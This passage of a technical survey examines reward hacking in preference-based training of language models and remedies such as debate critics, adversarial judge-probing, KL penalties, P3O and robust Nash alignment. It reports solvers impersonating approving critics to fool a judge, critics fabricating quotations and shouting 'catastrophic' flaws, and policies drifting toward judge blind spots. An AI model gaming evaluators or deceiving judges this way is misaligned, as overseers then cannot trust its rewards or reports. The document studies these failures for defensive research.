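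Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the solver's answer, and with a run that rewarded correct answers directly. The table gives accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy (%) | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7 | Stays near the peak |
| Known answers | 77.3 | Levels off |

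Debate's peak is 2.1 points above the baseline's, about 45 percent of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and training on known answers. After the baseline's peak, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, so developers without known answers could not have told when to stop. Debate's more useful advantage is that the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, while in the baseline that correlation declined steadily.

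The baseline solver had learned to write remarks in which a supposed judge or critic approved the solver's answer. About 90 percent of its responses contained these remarks when training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as the judge began to repeat the solver's steps instead of checking them.

One of the problems concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The solver counted the subsets of the first seven letters that might still be on the pile, assumed that letter 9 always came next, and answered 2⁷ = 128. It added comments from an imaginary critic who found no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer. A real critic could have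 objected in one sentence that the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or that it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704.

An answer to any problem can claim approval that nobody gave. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from known answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy can learn a habit from only a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it on every problem.

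With a critic present, the solver did not develop the impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and it evaluated the expression at the edge of what it thought was the allowed range. The critic replied, within its 100-word limit, that the relevant cubic equation has only one real root at this edge, but the problem needs three, so the value cannot occur. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer.

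The difference in peak accuracy is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. The calculated probability that debate has the higher peak is 99.87 percent, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so by any given step the debate solver had trained less against the judge. This could explain part of the delay before its accuracy suffered, but probably not all of it. When Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from neighbouring checkpoints, both had largely stopped improving by about 40 percent of the way through training, and accuracy held steady after that. A baseline run with the same learning rate and batch split would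 be a cleaner comparison.

### The same judge with a rival instead of a critic

In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues also ran a close variant of the preference game. The policy wrote two solutions to a problem, the frozen judge chose which was better, and the winner received a reward of 1 and the loser 0. They had hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from being fooled by a wrong one.

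The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared solutions than in the baseline, where the judge saw one solution at a time. The researchers' explanation is that the judge often chose between solutions using criteria other than correctness, and that comparisons trained the policy more efficiently to meet those criteria.

This run used two copies and one fixed pairwise judge, with known answers as the hidden check, and the copies drifted. The evidence is thin because Kenton and colleagues measured performance on the training problems and did not analyse what the policy had learned to do. They compared a pairwise judge with one that sees single solutions, so the result doesn't show whether a changing rival is better or worse than a fixed one.

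They did find signs that the critic has to keep training. In other preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and neither did debate in which the judge could declare a draw. A solver can presumably learn which mistakes a frozen critic misses, much as it learns which ones the judge misses, but a critic that is still training can start to look for them.

### The critic also exploits the judge

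The debate results depend on limiting what the critic shows the judge to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

This resembles the last row of the table of invented critics, where right and wrong answers both earn almost nothing. That would explain why the solver stopped learning, but would not by itself explain a collapse. One possible cause is interference between the two roles, which Kenton and colleagues list as a drawback of having one network play both.

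The limit reduced the problem but did not remove it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that critiques still pointed out real mistakes, but also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the answer because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although accuracy stayed stable.

Instructions did little to restrain the critic. In most runs it was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solver. The reward also overrode bad instructions. A solver prompted to give convincing wrong answers went back to solving the problems during training, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

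The critic was more dishonest with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solver's answer or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer, and the solver nearly matched the accuracy it reached with the ordinary judge. But the solver's replies came to rely on bold type, capitals and accusations.

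Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some of this. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they note that developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic's lies do no harm if the judge usually detects them. They worry more about the word limit, which may keep the critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake.

A separate experiment suggests that the obstacle is often the judge, not the critic's ability to find mistakes. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the known answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying answers as right or wrong itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict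 too rarely. The critic's task is easier in ordinary debate because it only has to argue that the answer is wrong, which it can do by finding mistakes or by exploiting the judge.

### Searching for comparisons that divide the judges

Debate can counter a judge's error during training without changing the judge or requiring anyone to identify where it goes wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) instead train an opponent to look for comparisons that the judge may get wrong, so that people can label them.

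They call a prompt with two responses an adversarial triplet if the judge clearly reverses the true preference. Their judge is an ensemble of five preference models. If M(y, y') is the average probability that the five give to y being better, the triplet is adversarial with margin ε when

[P*(y, y') − 1/2] × [M(y, y') − 1/2] < 0 and |P*(y, y') − 1/2| > ε

The first condition holds when the true preference and the ensemble's average fall on opposite sides of 0.5. The second rules out near-ties, where a reversal hardly matters. If people prefer y with probability 0.85 and the ensemble's average is 0.4, the triplet is adversarial for any ε below 0.35.

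Nobody knows P* for a newly written pair, so Formenti and colleagues use disagreement among the five models as a substitute. The Leader writes a response, and the Follower reads it and writes an alternative. The Follower's reward is the variance of the models' probabilities, and the Leader's reward is higher when that variance is lower. The Follower searches for alternatives that divide the models, while the Leader learns to write responses for which such alternatives are hard to find.

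Both players and all five judges started from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each judge trained on about 10,000 comparisons from its own set of prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled the comparisons in place of people, and its preferences counted as the true ones in the tests. On held-out comparisons, disagreement among the judges was a useful but rough guide to error. The ensemble was right on 92.0 percent of the tenth of comparisons where the judges disagreed least and on 59.4 percent of the tenth where they disagreed most.

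To measure what training added, Formenti and colleagues set a threshold that a tenth of the starting models' pairs exceeded, and flagged every pair above it. They labelled 1,600 pairs each from the starting models and the trained players. The first row below is based on samples of 5,000 pairs from each.

| Share of all pairs | Starting models (%) | Trained players (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.0 | 33.7 |
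| Flagged and reversed | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Flagged and reversed, with ε = 0.3 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Reversed, flagged or not | 34.3 | 19.4 |

Training more than doubled the number of flagged errors per pair written, but it did not increase the number per label, and having people label pairs costs much more than writing them. Errors made up 29.7 percent of the trained players' flagged pairs, compared with about 44 percent of the starting models' (4.4 out of 10.0 in the table). With near-ties excluded, the figures are roughly 22 and 26 percent. Developers with a fixed labelling budget might therefore find more errors by sampling many pairs from the starting models and labelling those on which the ensemble disagrees.

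Training the players could still be worth the effort if they trigger errors that the starting models seldom do, because a policy in training may trigger those errors too. Formenti and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether labelling the pairs that trigger these errors makes a judge more robust.

Avoiding disputed responses is a mild form of pessimism about the judge, and it did not seem to hurt the Leader. In 54.9 percent of comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Flash preferred the Leader's responses to those of a policy trained by Nash learning, although the Leader's reward never depended on being preferred.

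### Does the Leader have to move?

To test this, Formenti and colleagues trained another Follower against a fixed Leader. They suspected that this Follower would exploit quirks in the Leader's responses, for instance by dividing the judges with answers that ignored the prompt.

The two Followers were tested on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a closing phrase. The Follower trained against a moving Leader met every requirement on 35.1 percent of prompts, and the other Follower did so on 28.3 percent. The one trained against a moving Leader also did better in eight of nine categories of instruction.

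A changing Leader therefore seems to keep the Follower's responses closer to what the prompt asks for, which makes the judge errors the Follower finds more relevant to ordinary use. But IFEval measures only how well a Follower follows instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a changing Leader helps it find more of the judges' errors.

### Errors that the judges share

The Follower gets no reward for an error that all five models share, because the variance is then zero. Shared errors are a serious risk because the five models started as the same network and learned from the same labeller. About half of the reversals among the trained players' pairs fell below the threshold, so people who labelled only flagged pairs would never see them. The ensembles that accepted the same wrong mathematics answers would have the same weakness.

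Formenti and colleagues also considered rewarding the Follower when the ensemble's average probability is close to one half. This measure of uncertainty detects errors better than variance does on a fixed set of comparisons, but it fails as a reward because the Follower can copy the Leader's response word for word. Every judge then returns exactly one half, and the Follower gets the maximum reward without finding an error. Variance avoids this problem because it is zero for identical responses.

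### What the opponent should see and earn

To expose the judge's errors, an opponent must read the other player's response and receive a higher reward when the judge is wrong about that response than when the judge is right. A rival in the preference game meets neither condition. The Follower in Pásztor and colleagues' game reads the response but has no such reward. The critic in a debate meets both conditions as long as the judge can tell a true objection from a false one.

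Whether an opponent's criticism can correct the judge depends on the kind of error. A judge that overlooked a wrong sum can check it once the critic points it out. A judge that prefers padded answers may already detect the padding, so pointing it out might not change the verdict. A critic facing such a judge might well do best by writing a long critique. All of DeepMind's debates were about final answers that are either right or wrong, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to separate from sound reasoning in subjective tasks.

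Ideally, the reward would depend on the true preference, and the opponent would be rewarded only when the judge had made a mistake. That requires labels from outside the game, and people can supply only a limited number. The opponent's critiques can help developers choose which answers people should label. In a debate, for example, developers could record the judge's verdict before and after the critique and send people the answers on which it changed. They would also need to send some on which it did not, because the verdict stays the same when the critique fails to correct the judge's error.

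## Which changes to the game limit the drift?

A critic gives the judge something new to read. Developers can also change the players' payoffs, the responses the opponent may use, or the judge's verdicts, while the judge still compares two responses. The simplest of these changes is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which most self-play methods already include in some form.

### How far can a response rise under the penalty?

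The first section gave this update rule for training with the penalty:

next(y) ∝ current(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × J(y, current))

At equilibrium the policy no longer changes, so "next" and "current" are the same policy π. Dividing both sides by π(y)^(1−ητ) and raising the result to the power 1/(ητ) gives

π(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(J(y, π)/τ)

The policy appears on both sides because each response's win rate depends on what the opponent writes. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. For any two responses y and y', it satisfies

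π(y)/π(y') = ref(y)/ref(y') × exp([J(y, π) − J(y', π)]/τ)

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in brackets is at most 1. The judge can therefore raise the odds of one response against another by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), however wrong it is. The same cap applies to a whole class of responses, such as all padded answers. It also holds in every round before equilibrium if training starts from the reference policy and ητ is at most 1.

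Whether the cap is low enough depends on how rare the error was initially. In the first worked example, A is a good answer, B is a mediocre one and E exploits a blind spot in the judge. Their starting probabilities are 0.50, 0.499 and 0.001. The table gives the equilibrium for several values of τ.

| τ | Cap, exp(1/τ) | A | B | E | Judged win rate over start | True win rate over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
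| 1 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.08 | 270,000 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.06 | 17 million | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

E overtakes A when τ falls below about 0.06. Once few B responses remain, E's win rate is about 0.4 higher than A's, but A starts out 500 times as common. E catches up when exp(0.4/τ) reaches 500, at τ = 0.4/ln 500, or about 0.064. The remaining B responses lower the exact threshold to 0.062.

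The best value of τ, about 0.13, gives a true win rate of 0.605, close to the peak of 0.61 that the run without a penalty reached at round 9. But developers would need a hidden check to find that value, because the judged win rate keeps rising as τ falls.

If E started at one in a million responses, the threshold would drop to about 0.03. If E started at one in ten, the threshold would be about 0.22, and a penalty that strong would also leave many B responses in place. The penalty works best against errors that the starting policy rarely makes.

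In practice, τ can be far too small for the cap to matter. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on summaries, self-play worked best at τ = 0.01, which allows an increase by a factor of exp(100), or about 10^43. At that setting, the length of training probably limits the drift more than the cap does.

### Distance from the start and reliability of the judge

Munos and colleagues also propose the penalty for cases where developers need to keep a model near a policy they know to be safe. Distance from that policy is a reasonable measure for this purpose, but it is only a rough guide to the judge's accuracy.

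Suppose the starting policy also has a response G, which is better than A and initially as rare as E. People have compared G with other responses hundreds of times but have never compared E with anything. If the judge gives both the same win rate, the equilibrium formula gives them equal shares at every value of τ. No setting of the penalty can admit G while excluding E, because the formula does not include the number of comparisons behind each win rate.

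Gupta and colleagues object that the policy exploits the judge if the penalty is too weak and hardly learns if it is too strong. On summaries, the best penalty weight was 1 for DPO and 0.1 for REINFORCE. Their own methods, which adjust the judge, used a weight of 0.00001.

They also say that REINFORCE, whose summaries had grown too long, stayed closer to the starting policy than their own methods did. That would be direct evidence that a small distance from the starting policy can hide drift. But according to the caption of the relevant graph, their own methods stayed closer, so this evidence is unreliable until someone resolves the contradiction.

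### What happens when caution covers missing data?

Gupta and colleagues instead start with all the judges that fit the human comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. These judges give similar verdicts where the data are plentiful, but their verdicts can differ greatly where the data are missing. A cautious designer scores each policy by the worst verdict from any of them.

With a reward model, assuming the worst case makes the policy avoid responses that nobody has compared, as intended, because their reward could be very low. But in the preference game, the opponent can also use those responses, and the worst-case judge may then prefer them to anything the policy writes.

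In the example from an earlier section, people always prefer response 1 to response 2, and nobody has compared either with response 3. The cautious player splits evenly between responses 1 and 3, which guarantees a score of only a quarter. No other strategy guarantees more, because two bad cases are consistent with the data. If the judge prefers response 3 to the other two and the opponent always gives response 3, the player scores half the share it gives to response 3. If the judge prefers response 1 to response 3 and the opponent always gives response 1, the player scores half the share it gives to response 1. The two shares add up to at most one, so the smaller of these scores is never above a quarter.

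If people would in fact always choose response 1 over response 3, this policy wins only a quarter of its comparisons with a policy that always gives response 1. In real training, the data omit nearly every response a model could write. Earlier guarantees for this kind of game required data for reliably comparing the solution with every possible response. Gupta and colleagues see no hope of meeting that condition with language models.

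### Restricting the opponent

One change is to restrict the opponent to responses that the data cover, while still assuming the worst about the judge. In the example, the opponent can give only responses 1 and 2. A player who always gives response 1 ties against response 1 and beats response 2, so its guaranteed score is one half. Moving any probability to response 3 lowers that guarantee, because a judge that prefers response 1 to response 3 still fits the data.

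The same reasoning keeps a policy away from E if the data cover A and B but not E. E might be excellent, but choosing it can only lower the guaranteed score.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues replace the list of permitted responses with a set of covered policies. They prove that the resulting cautious policy, written π̂ here, satisfies

P*(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered policy π. The symbols have these meanings:

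- P* is the true preference, so the left side is the cautious policy's true win rate against π.
- ε is the most that any two judges that fit the data can disagree, on average, about pairs of responses from the policy that supplied the data.
- C says how far coverage stretches. When two covered policies supply the responses, the average squared disagreement between two such judges is at most C times what it is on pairs from the data. A policy is certain to qualify if it makes no response more than √C times as likely as it was in the data.

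With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the guaranteed win rate is 0.37. Raising ε to 0.01 lowers it to 0.10, and once Cε reaches 1/16 the guarantee is zero. So the theorem is informative only when judges that fit the data agree closely and the competing policy stays near the data.

It also assumes that the true preference is one of the judges that fit the data. If hurried labellers systematically chose padded answers over better ones, every judge in the set would score padded answers higher, and being cautious about missing data would not help.

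Caution can also mean passing up a good response. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with three responses, one of them rarely sampled. They drew 500 comparisons and searched a grid of policies and judges for the cautious solution. A version that mildly restricted the opponent did consistently well when the rarely sampled response was bad. When that response was good, trusting the fitted judge could work better, even with few comparisons.

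### How P3O adjusts the judge

The exact game is too hard to solve when the players are language models, so Gupta and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called P3O (Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization). The worst-case judge always favors the opponent, so the two players have different roles, and the proof that one network can play both no longer applies. P3O still builds the opponent from past versions of the policy.

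Training begins with the reference policy as both policy and opponent, and with the judge that best fits the human choices. Each step then has four parts:

1. The policy and the opponent each write a response. The opponent is a running average of the policy's past parameters, and a setting α can mix in the policy that supplied the data.
2. The policy takes a small step that raises its win rate with the current judge, minus the usual penalty for distance.
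3. The judge takes a small step that lowers the policy's win rate, but pays a charge for changing its verdicts on pairs like those in the data.
4. The running average moves 0.25 percent of the way toward the new policy.

In the third part, the judge minimizes

J(π, opponent) + λ × KL(fitted judge, current judge)

where the KL term is an average over pairs like those in the data, and λ sets the charge. The published formula subtracts this term, which appears to be a sign error, since Gupta and colleagues describe the term as keeping the judge close to the fitted one.

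An example shows how this takes coverage into account. Suppose the policy writes E 12 percent of the time and the opponent writes it 10 percent of the time, while all their other responses are A. Changing J(E, A) from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the policy's win rate by 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The penalty for this change is λ × f × 1.76, where f is the share of data pairs that compare E with A. With λ = 32, the value used for summaries, the reduction in win rate exceeds the penalty only if f is below about 3 in 10,000. A preference that few comparisons support can therefore be reversed, while one that people have often confirmed mostly remains.

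The calculation also suggests that P3O may be better at stopping a habit while it spreads than at removing one that both players already have. If the policy and opponent write E equally often, the win rate is one half however the judge rates E, so reversing the verdict gains nothing. Reversing it benefits the judge only for habits that the policy has taken up within roughly the last 400 steps, at this averaging rate.

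In the experiments on summaries and conversations described earlier, P3O avoided most of the lengthening seen in self-play with a fixed judge. However, those runs used α = 0, which left out the restriction on the opponent. Gupta and colleagues argue that this made no difference because the reference policy was similar to the one that supplied the data. But the opponent was an average of policies that had moved away from the reference policy, and a penalty weight of 0.00001 did almost nothing to keep them close to it. The runs are therefore evidence for adjusting the judge but not for restricting the opponent. Gupta and colleagues also tried values of α above zero on both tasks but do not show the results.

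The guarantee does not hold for P3O either, because one step in P3O's derivation replaces the cautious player's score with an upper bound on that score, and a policy can raise the bound without raising the score.

### Judges close to the estimate

P3O decides which verdicts to doubt by looking at where the data came from. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, instead consider every judge within a fixed distance of the fitted one. If the fitted judge gives a pair the probability p*, changing it to p costs

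p log(p/p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p*))

A judge is in the set if its total cost over all pairs of responses to a prompt is at most a budget ρ. The main policy, called the leader, maximizes its worst-case result, including the usual penalty, over all opponents and all judges in this set.

Finding the worst combination of opponent and judge is computationally hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a penalty and solve a related game with four players. The leader and a player that sets the size of the penalty try to raise the payoff, while the opponent (the follower) and the judge try to lower it. All four update together, and the leader's final policy is the average of its policies over all rounds.

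The penalty that sets the cap also sets a floor on the follower's probabilities. The follower's best reply is proportional to ref(y) × exp(−w/τ), where w is the leader's win rate against y, so it never gives a response less than exp(−1/τ) times its reference probability. Ahmed and colleagues can therefore impose this floor on the follower without changing the solution. The follower keeps using every response the reference policy can give, including responses that appear in no comparisons, which Gupta and colleagues remove from the opponent's choices.

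The convergence proof leaves an error of at least ρ/(4τ) unless a further condition holds. With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, two values from Ahmed and colleagues' first experiment, that minimum would be 1, the full range of a win rate. They state that none of their experiments verifies a guarantee.

#### Three experiments

The first experiment used 60 small games with three responses each. The judge's preferences formed a cycle of two clear preferences and one near-tie that a small change could reverse. A policy trained as if the fitted judge were accurate ended 0.032 below the best possible worst-case score for ρ = 0.2, while the robust policy came within 0.0014 of it. When the test budget matched the training budget, the robust policy did better in all 60 games.

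Policies trained with ρ = 0.4 were too cautious when the judge could change only a little, so they did worse on average than the ordinary policy.

In the second experiment, a model wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 film reviews from IMDb. Of three simulated groups of readers, one preferred detailed writing, one concise and one balanced, and the fitted judge gave the groups equal weight. Ahmed and colleagues then sampled judges with other weights and counted how many preferred the robust policy to the ordinary one. An average of at least 76.6 percent preferred it at every setting, rising to 98.6 percent when both budgets were smallest. Larger training budgets gave slightly worse results.

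These percentages count judges, so a judge that prefers the robust policy with probability 0.501 counts as much as one that prefers it with probability 0.9. The penalty may also explain part of the result. At equilibrium, a rival can win more than half its comparisons with the ordinary policy under the fitted judge only if it has moved further from the reference policy than the ordinary policy has. The sampled judges are spread around the fitted one, so if the ordinary policy had converged, such lopsided results suggest that the robust policy moved further.

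The third experiment is closest to the training runs in earlier sections. Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the fitted judge. PairRM's preferences formed cycles in 1.4 percent of the triples they checked. Three outside language models compared the robust policy's summaries with those of Nash-MD. The robust policy won between 57.7 and 73.2 percent of comparisons in five of the six combinations of evaluator and budget, and 49.2 percent in the sixth.

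This result is encouraging, but the adjustable judge may not be its only cause, because the robust method also replaced Nash-MD's opponent with a separately trained one. The outside models may also share some of PairRM's preferences.

### Why a small budget misses a large error

A budget measured from the fitted judge protects against slightly wrong verdicts. Changing a preference of 0.54 to a tie takes a budget of only 0.003. But in the A, B and E example, the judge prefers E to A with probability 0.9, and changing that to a tie takes a budget of 0.51. Even with ρ = 0.4, the largest training budget in the small games, the judge least favourable to E within that budget would still prefer E to A with probability 0.55.

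People prefer A and B to E nine times out of ten. A set that included this true preference would need a budget of about 3.5, enough to reverse both verdicts. With a budget that large, the judge could also reverse many correct verdicts, and the policy would have little left to learn from.

The penalty formula treats confident verdicts as reliable. A judge can reach 0.9 because people made hundreds of comparisons or because it extrapolated from unrelated responses, and the penalty for changing the verdict is the same in both cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest setting ρ from the amount of data, but a single budget does not distinguish the pairs that lack data. A lower penalty for changing verdicts based on few comparisons would bring the method closer to P3O.

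The version for language models is somewhat more flexible, because its budget limits how far the judge's verdicts can move on average across the sampled pairs. With ρ = 0.05, the largest value in the Qwen runs, the judge could fully reverse its verdict on E against A as long as such pairs made up less than 3 percent of the sample. Once E had spread further, the budget would be too small for a full reversal, so this protection is strongest early in the drift.

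### What if developers correct the error directly?

When developers know about a bias in the judge, they can correct the judge or subtract a penalty from the reward. Either change can work for that bias, but the policy can still drift toward another one.

Suppose the worked example also includes a response F, which states guesses as facts. F starts as one in a thousand responses, and the judge wrongly prefers it to A and to B with probability 0.7. The judge also prefers E to F with probability 0.7. As long as the judge wrongly favors E, F never rises above about 2 percent of responses, and developers might not notice it. If they correct every verdict on E before training, A becomes the most common response at first, but F overtakes it at about round 35.

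Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a similar shift in a trained model. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's scores, with a penalty for each token. Their setup had no pairwise judge, but the shift requires only that the reward still contains another error after developers correct the first. The table compares runs with no penalty to runs with the largest penalty, averaged over four seeds.

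| Measure | No charge | Largest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. The model may have become more confident because hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower anyway, as Fein and colleagues found in the tests described earlier. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having less room to work out an answer, although scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change.

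Some biases increased, but the model's tendency to change its answer to please the user did not change significantly. Developers therefore cannot assume that optimization will exploit all the remaining errors equally.

#### Why testing the corrected judge is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same while the starting policy varies, and the outcomes range from success to a loss of true quality.

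In the example with F, a policy that never writes F improves after the correction, while one that writes it once in a thousand responses eventually drifts toward it. The corrected judge gets the same test score in both cases because the test does not depend on which policy developers will train.

A published method for removing the link between length and reward reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses to AlpacaEval's prompts. But a policy learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter responses. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

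To test whether a correction has removed a bias from the reward, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training against the corrected reward, or at least using it to select among many responses, with two or more starting policies. Developers should then measure true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though these measurements cannot rule out a shift to a habit that nobody measured. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone.

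### Comparing the remedies

The table also includes three remedies from earlier sections: having the judge solve the task first, retraining it on new labels, and adding a critic.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for distance from the reference policy | The starting policy rarely makes the error | Errors that are already common; how to choose τ without a hidden check |
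| Worst-case judge with a restricted opponent | The true preference fits the data, and judges that fit the data agree closely on covered responses | Systematic errors in the labels; good responses outside the data; how well the restriction works on language models, since no results are published |
| P3O's adjustable judge | Few comparisons in the data support the error | Errors in the labels; habits that the policy and its past average already share |
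| Robust Nash Alignment | The true preference is close to the fitted judge | Confident errors in a blind spot |
| Correcting one known bias | Developers know which error matters, and no other error can take its place | Drift toward an error they did not measure |
| Judge that solves the task first | The task has an answer to match, and the judge can find it | Open-ended writing; the judge's own mistakes |
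| Judge retrained during training | New labels are mostly right and include the error | Errors that the new labels miss or share |
| Critic that reads the answer | True objections sway the judge more than false ones | Matters of taste; critics that exploit the judge |
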